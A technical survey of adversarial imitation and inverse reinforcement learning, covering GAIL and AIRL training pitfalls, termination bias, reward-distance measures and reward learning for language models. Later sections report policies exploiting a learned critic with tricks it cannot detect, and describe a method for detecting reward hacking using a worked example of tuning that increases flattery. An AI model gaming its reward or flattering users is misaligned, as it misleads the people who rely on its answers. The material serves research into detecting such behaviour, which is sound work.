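Rescaling every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often affected results more than the choice of algorithm did, improving them on some tasks and worsening them on others. If the scaling constants change during training, the frozen reward has to include their final values, because the network's output is meaningless without them.

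### Optimiser and updates

SAC and similar methods needed far fewer environment steps than PPO. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL can take 25 million steps with TRPO and about 10 million with PPO. Their version trains both the policy and the discriminator on stored past steps, which reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of 10 on average.

AIRL is a poor fit for this approach because its formula contains only the current policy's action probabilities. Including log π was harmful mainly in runs with SAC. PPO is therefore the safer choice for learning an AIRL reward, although it needs more data. Zhang and colleagues also recommend PPO.

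Starting from a cloned policy helped little overall, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly made it worse. Giving the discriminator two updates per policy update instead of one improved results slightly on the hand tasks. The learning rate mattered more. Without a regulariser, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times smaller than the policy's.

### Regularisation

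A regulariser keeps the discriminator from fitting accidental details of the demonstrations. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. A gradient penalty increases the loss when the slope of the output differs from a target value. Dropout, which is standard in supervised learning, randomly switches off inputs and units during training.

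Spectral normalisation did best overall in the large study, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without a regulariser.

That ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran GAIL on three simplified Atari games with regulariser settings from the 2021 study. On a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. On a new kind of task, it makes sense to start without a regulariser.

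### How episodes end

Most reinforcement learning code assigns a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. This is harmless when the reward is known, but a learned reward may be positive at every step, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, or negative at every step, which gives it a reason to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that this **termination bias** strongly affects adversarial methods.

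Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs ½ for every step. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward depends only on how long the episode lasts:

| Policy's reward | Per step | Ends after 10 steps | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | +0.69 | 6.6 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.6 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the first reward learns to stay alive, and an agent with the second learns to end the episode quickly. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily classifies the policy's steps correctly, so most rewards are negative and the agent again learns to end the episode quickly.

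This bias can look like successful imitation. On the Hopper task, where an episode ends when a one-legged robot falls over, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at ½ and used no demonstrations. The agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

When the task is to finish quickly, the same reward favors delay. For example, suppose an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends, but can also step back from 2 to 1. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal, while the current policy steps back once per episode. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for the step from 1 to 2, ⅔ for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, so GAIL's rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route, 2.44 for the route with one detour and 34.8 for going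 back and forth forever.

The remedy is an **absorbing state**, a special state that leads only to itself. Every finished episode, in both the demonstrations and the policy's data, gets an extra move to this state after its last step. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else. The discriminator then learns a reward r_abs for having finished, and the end of an episode has a value of γ · r_abs/(1 − γ) instead of zero. If the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, this adds 62.7 to the return for finishing after ten steps under GAIL's reward. The total is then 69.3, the same as for never finishing.

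In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block. GAIL failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, but the version with an absorbing state learned the task quickly. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than other rewards on tasks where good behaviour prolongs the episode, but that adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents given an always-positive reward ran every episode to the time limit.

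Making all episodes equally long also removes the bias. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this because the rules for ending an episode reveal information about the task. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes for locomotion, but fixed lengths significantly lowered scores on the Atari-style games, so they kept variable lengths for those games. AIRL did poorly on them, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the game. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) instead adds a "Done" action to the end of each demonstration, so the policy learns when to stop.

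Existing software may have the bias built in. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on two small tasks in which the agent can end the episode early. The true reward is +1 per step in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations matched the demonstrator on the first task but did worse than random on the second, while the third succeeded only on the second. Running both tasks before a serious experiment is a quick check for the bias. Dropping r_abs when retraining on a frozen reward also brings the bias back.

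### Signs of failure

**The discriminator stays near 100% accuracy.** This is normal in the first rounds, when the policy acts almost at random. Later it often means that the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations. In the hospital example, even the best classifier is right only 84% of the time, because the recorded trips overlap with the poor sampler's trips. One can check for memorising by holding back a few demonstrations from training and testing whether the discriminator classifies them correctly.

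An overconfident discriminator affects GAIL and AIRL differently. If D is 0.01 at one step and 0.001 at another, GAIL's rewards are 0.010 and 0.001, a difference so small that the policy has almost nothing to learn from. AIRL's rewards are −4.6 and −6.9, which still separate the two steps, but the more negative reward increases the policy's incentive to end the episode. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate, regularising it or using a smaller network may help.

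**The discriminator is at 50% accuracy but the policy is poor.** Perfect imitation also produces 50% accuracy, so the figure is hard to interpret without an independent measure of the policy, such as how often it completes the task. One way to find the cause is to train a fresh, unregularised classifier on the same data. If it can distinguish expert from policy trajectories on held-out data, the original discriminator was too weak or learned too slowly. If it can't, the inputs probably lack the relevant information, as when the policy's mistakes are in its actions but the discriminator receives only states.

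**The reward depends on an irrelevant cue.** Camera position or lighting may differ between the demonstrations and the policy's episodes. The opening frames can be used to test for this, since the policy has not yet done anything right or wrong. If the discriminator can distinguish the two sources from these frames, it is using something other than the behaviour. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) uses early frames to constrain the discriminator during training. Using between one and 20 frames per episode worked well on two robot tasks, and performance gradually fell with more.

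**The importance weights have collapsed.** This affects Guided Cost Learning and other methods that estimate Z from weighted samples. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. If 99 trajectories have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 149²/2,599, or about 8.5 out of 100. When the weights collapse, the gradient jumps whenever a new trajectory with a large weight enters the batch.

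Long trajectories make collapse likely. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the effective share of a large sample is e^(−σ²), which is about 37% for σ = 1 and 0.012% for σ = 3. A trajectory of 100 steps reaches σ = 3 if each step independently adds a deviation of 0.3 to the log weight. Smaller policy updates and adding demonstrations to the samples both help. But a high effective sample size can also mean that the sample has missed the best trajectories, as in the hospital example.

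### Inspecting the reward

The easiest test of a finished reward is to compute it for a few situations, such as reaching the goal, narrowly missing it, crashing, and states that the demonstrator never visited. This would have shown that the middle-lane driving reward ranked leaving the road above changing lanes.

The learned reward for a single step can mislead because it may include shaping. Comparing whole trajectories with the same start, end and length is safer, since shaping adds the same amount to each. Passing this test rules out gross errors only in the situations chosen.

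### Measuring the distance to a known reward

If the true reward is known, one can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or **EPIC distance**, which does this in four steps.

1. **Choose the transitions.** Pick a coverage distribution over transitions (s, a, s') on which to compare the rewards, and separate distributions over states and actions for the averages in step 2.
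2. **Remove shaping.** Replace each reward with C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γr(s',A,S') − r(s,A,S') − γr(S,A,S')], where the capital letters stand for random states and actions.
3. **Correlate.** Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two results over the chosen transitions. This ignores differences in scale.
4. **Convert to a distance.** The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

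Suppose an agent can move between places A, B and C, and the true rewards for arriving there are 2, 1 and 0, but the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. When a reward depends only on the next state, step 2 just subtracts the average, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. If all three places are equally likely, ρ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. A retraining test would miss this error as long as the agent can reach A, because it would go there under either reward.

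Step 2 removes shaping. For example, if we add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the true reward, with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the reward for moving from B to C changes from 0 to −10, but C(s,a,s') stays at −1.

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance on the maze from the AIRL paper. They included two rewards learned from more informative data and one, "Mirage", that they designed to defeat the test. The last three columns give true returns.

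| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
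| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

A small distance predicted good policies in both mazes. Both AIRL policies imitated well, but their rewards failed even in the original maze. This contradicts the near-perfect transfer that Fu and colleagues reported for the state-only version. It also shows how much AIRL's results vary between implementations.

The Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from random actions and almost zero with transitions from an expert. The distance rose to 0.40 only with a mixture of the two, which sometimes reached the spot. How much a small distance can be trusted therefore depends on how well the transitions cover the environment.

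EPIC also guarantees that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖r‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward and K measures how badly the chosen transitions under-represent those of the optimal policies. The bound also holds under new dynamics, but it is very loose. With 16 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be 1,024. At γ = 0.99, and with rewards of size 1, the distance must be below about 0.0001 before the bound rules out any possible loss.

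*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises this bound because it depends on the size of the reward, not on the gap between the best and worst policies. Heavy shaping can make the reward large without changing that gap. The paper's alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, computes the value function V of a fixed policy, such as a random one, under each reward. It then replaces each reward with the average of r(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s) over the next states, divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards. This distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below.

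On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, this measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, although the real distance is 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates still put the two rewards in the right order, so they can be used to rank rewards but not to confirm that a particular reward is correct.

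STARC distances also depend on the dynamics, so a small distance in the training environment doesn't guarantee a small one elsewhere. If the reward will be transferred to a new environment, one should compute the distance with that environment's dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that finding value functions takes considerably more computation than EPIC's averages, while EPIC needs data that cover most transitions.

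### Retraining and transfer

A retraining test requires at least one full policy training, and usually several because results vary between runs. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that rewards from modern adversarial methods consistently fail this test, even in the original environment. The paper explains that older methods retrained the policy fully after every reward update, so each reward had to work on its own, whereas nothing ensures that the final reward from GAIL or AIRL can train a new policy from scratch. The separate reward network in f-IRL did pass the test.

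Their remedies are to combine several reward networks, reset the policy at random times during training and use a more stable loss. *BC-IRL* (2023) attributes the problem to the maximum-entropy objective itself, which raises rewards around the demonstrations without capturing the distance to the goal. The BC-IRL method adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it moves closer to the demonstrations.

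A test may fail because of the policy optimiser, and training another policy on the true reward with the same budget helps check for this. Passing shows that the learned reward can produce good behaviour from scratch under the original dynamics, but not that it ranks the remaining options correctly. In the example with three places, the agent still goes to A even if the reward ranks the other two in the wrong order.

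A transfer test that closes A would reveal the mistake, because the agent would then go to C, the worst place. But each changed environment tests only the parts of the reward that affect decisions there, so a pass is evidence that the reward works for that change and similar ones. Small differences in score also mean little. In the maze with the moved wall, the agent trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored higher than the one trained on the true reward, which must be due to chance or to easier training.

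With real human data there is usually no true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned with different methods or from different datasets, since a reward that several of them agree on is more likely to be right. This only helps if the methods don't share the same error. If two methods both converged to log π_E, the EPIC distance between their rewards would be zero, but both rewards would leave the agent pushing at the blocked passage.

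## Learning rewards for language models from example answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a choice, so inverse reinforcement learning applies. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy π(a|s) is the language model itself. The demonstrations are example answers from people or stronger models. Sun and van der Schaar survey this work in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

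The dynamics are hard to learn for a robot but trivial for a language model. Choosing a token adds it to the end of the text, so every action has one known result, and the path model and maximum causal entropy agree. The dynamics also never change, so there is no direct equivalent of testing a learned reward under new dynamics. The practical test is to use the reward with a different language model or a different kind of prompt and see if it still works.

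### Why the exact sum is still impossible

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers. The exact fit could handle a billion routes through 30 junctions because the routes shared roads. Different texts never merge into a shared state, because the state is the whole text so far. A backward pass would therefore have to visit every possible text.

Nobody can list the features either, because the properties that make a proof valid or a poem good are hard to count, unlike length. Most of these studies therefore use a language model as the reward network and replace the exact sum over possible answers with samples from the policy.

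The demonstrations also determine, at best, only the total reward of each answer, up to a constant for each prompt. Shaping can still move reward from one token to another within an answer, so learning a reward for single reasoning steps requires a further assumption.

### Fine-tuning is behavioural cloning

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on example answers, maximises Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over their tokens. This is behavioural cloning, and it drifts in the same way because the model generates each answer by continuing its own text, including its mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a worst-case bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the answer's length, so the bound is a hundred times larger for an answer ten times as long.

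Fine-tuning on answers also does little to teach reasoning. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought z before its answer a to question q, but most datasets contain only answers. The probability of an answer is then Σ π(a,z|q), summed over every possible chain, which is impractical to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum by learning a reward r(a,q) for the answer alone. They train the policy to maximise this reward minus β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model π_ref. The best policy is

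π(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(a,q)/β) / Z(q)

and the gradient of the examples' log-probability is

∇L = (1/β) · (E_demo[∇r] − E_π[∇r])

This is the maximum-entropy gradient again. Because the reward ignores z, the policy can develop whatever reasoning leads to good answers.

### Between fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that it differs from fine-tuning by a single term. Their method minimises the average, over the demonstrator's tokens, of

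−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))²

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the implied reward, so the extra term penalises large rewards and ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and on a PaLM 2 model, on tasks including summarisation, translation and school maths. It scored slightly better than fine-tuning and produced more varied answers. One update of the largest T5 model took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for fine-tuning. Sampling new text would have added another 1.82 seconds, and in a test on a smaller model it improved variety but barely changed accuracy. They explain that a model can't undo a mistake if it can only append text, so practising on its own mistakes teaches it little about recovery. GAIL worked on T5 only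 when it started from a fine-tuned model, and they found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

The learned rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard summary score and 0.43 with a translation score, but only 0.17 with correctness in maths. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not train a new policy on these rewards.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning is itself a special case of IQ-Learn, with no discounting and no reward penalty. The log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model are then a reward plus shaping. By itself this adds nothing, because a policy trained on log π with the usual entropy bonus just copies π. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

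r(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s)

The reward is high for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. The fine-tuned model was then trained further on the same 100,000 prompts, with this reward held fixed. Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, the new policy won 55–67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o as judge. It won only 40–51% when the reward was computed without subtracting the log-probabilities from halfway through training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without the subtraction each extra token lowers the total reward and the policy learns to stop early. In these experiments, each reward was used to train only the model it came from.

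### Learning to reason from answers

Cai and colleagues use one language model as both the policy and the critic, their name for the discriminator. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, a critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess, so the reward becomes noise. Their critic instead reads two answers to the same question, one from the demonstrator and one from the policy, and either picks the one it judges to be the demonstrator's or declares a tie. In the maths experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever the critic's confidence is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer and 0.6 for a tie.

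The method, called RARO, was tested on Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of general maths problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the policy's poems with published poems, and the score is the share of comparisons that the policy's poems won. A verifier is a program that checks answers.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
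|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The critic is also useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy in a knockout tournament raised DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. But Cai and colleagues did not use it to train a new model, and they report that its preferences can differ greatly between training steps. A frozen critic might therefore be a poor reward.

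*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge, which can be larger than the policy. The judge is given a single answer without the reasoning, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to that answer being a reference example. On four-digit multiplication, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched training with an exact checker. On a version of Countdown in which the policy writes its expression into a small program, fine-tuning reached about 45%, while training with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook training with the exact checker after 4,000 steps. The runs that used only a judge were longer than the baseline runs, so the comparison does not control for the amount of training.

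The study's hardest task was writing abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. Human scientists and language-model judges found the policy's abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than those of leading general-purpose models. This is good evidence of imitation, but a convincing abstract can describe poor research, whereas a multiplication answer that is indistinguishable from the reference is correct. The training judge was used for only one policy. With perfect imitation it would give every answer ½, as in GAIL, so it couldn't serve as a reward for training another policy.

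### Rewards for single reasoning steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), to score reasoning at every token, every 15th token or only the last one. Unlike in AIRL, the discriminator leaves out the policy's probabilities, and the policy's reasoning counts as a positive example if it reaches the demonstrator's answer. The negative examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and demonstrations with planted errors.

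D therefore learns to recognise reasoning that leads to the right answer, whatever its source, and its output needn't approach ½ as the policy improves. In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K school maths problems was 56% with these labels and 31% without answer matching. When answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, comparing them with the demonstrator's answer does the same job as an external verifier, though Fanconi and colleagues say the method doesn't need one.

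The experiments tested three models on school maths, medical questions and a broad science test. With the best of three scoring intervals chosen for each case, the method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. The clear gains were all in school maths, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with the method, 70.1% with fine-tuning and 89.0% when trained with a verifier. On the other two datasets, Llama 3.1 did better with fine-tuning, while the other models gained about two points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Scoring every token was risky, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy to 38.4%.

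Fanconi and colleagues provide the best evidence that learned rewards can be reused. They used rewards learned with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 to choose among 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.0 points in all 18 combinations of reward and task, including those where the reward came from a different dataset. The rewards can also help locate errors. When the researchers planted a single mistake in a correct solution, the sharpest fall in the reward learned with Llama came within one token of the mistake in 66% of cases, compared with 12% by chance. However, choosing among finished answers is an easier test than training a new policy, because the policy can learn to produce answers that the reward scores too highly.

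### When fine-tuning does as well

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to hand-chosen features. It describes each answer with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and length. A logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their products has 44 weights, which a person can inspect. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1's answers for adults and for children, and the policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table gives the trained policy's win rates against the original model, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, excluding ties.

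| Training | 500 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then average of the two scores | – | 73.8% |

With 4,000 examples, fine-tuning alone beat the learned reward alone. Wiliński and colleagues reply that the reward works best as a second stage after fine-tuning, and the last two rows suggest that learning the weights matters at that stage. Without fine-tuning first, however, the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did as well as the learned reward (72.4%). Those scores also reflect another model's judgement, so the gain over fine-tuning doesn't come from the demonstrations alone. Wiliński and colleagues refitted the reward as each policy changed and did not test it on a new policy.

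### Cost and exploitation

Training a critic takes extra computation. RARO limits this by using one model as both policy and critic, which kept each step only 15% slower than training with a verifier on Countdown and 32% slower on DeepMath. But RARO also needs more steps, because the critic has to learn before its reward is useful. Wulfmeier and colleagues' offline method takes less computation because it generates no text during training.

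The policy can also learn to exploit the reward. When Cai and colleagues trained their critic only on recent answers, the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic no longer detected. After about 300 steps the critic's own reward swung wildly, and eventually the critic output only ties. The smallest model reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 41.3% when half of the critic's training pairs came from a store of past answers. Bou and colleagues skip updates to the judge when it becomes too accurate, and in their grant experiment they also replay old answers and change the reward gradually. These measures stabilise training but don't guarantee a sound reward. Fanconi and colleagues saw the learned reward rise without a lasting gain in accuracy.

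Where a verifier exists, it can be kept as a safeguard. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifier with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations. The verifier still determines whether an answer is correct, while the discriminator rewards qualities that are hard to check, such as style.

### Reconstructing the reward behind a tuned model

Developers often tune language models by fitting a reward to people's comparisons of answers and then training the model on it. Someone with access only to the tuned model can try to recover that reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tests this on toxic language. The researchers train a reward model, tune language models on it, apply inverse reinforcement learning to the tuned models and compare the recovered reward with the original. Most language studies lack a known true reward for this comparison. According to Wiliński and colleagues,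 the researchers also fine-tuned policies with the recovered rewards, one of the few cases in which such rewards have been reused in training.

*IR³* (2026) uses a similar reconstruction to look for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. It assumes that the tuned model's probabilities are π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y))/Z(x), where π₀ is the model before tuning. The method mixes one answer from the tuned model with K answers from the original and trains r to pick out the tuned one. If that is answer i, the probability of the whole set is exp(r(x,yᵢ))/Z(x) times the product of π₀ over all the answers. Z(x) and the product are the same for every i, so the chance that answer i is the tuned one is

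exp(r(x,yᵢ)) / Σ exp(r(x,yⱼ))

and neither Z nor π₀ has to be computed.

Suppose the original model flatters the user in 10% of its answers to a prompt and is otherwise frank, and tuning raises the share of flattery to 30%. The recovered reward for flattery is then higher than the reward for frankness by log(0.3/0.1) − log(0.7/0.9) ≈ 1.35, although the tuned model is still usually frank. The recovered reward can therefore show what tuning encouraged before it dominates the model's behaviour. But adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect in the formula, so the recovered reward can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than one to another.
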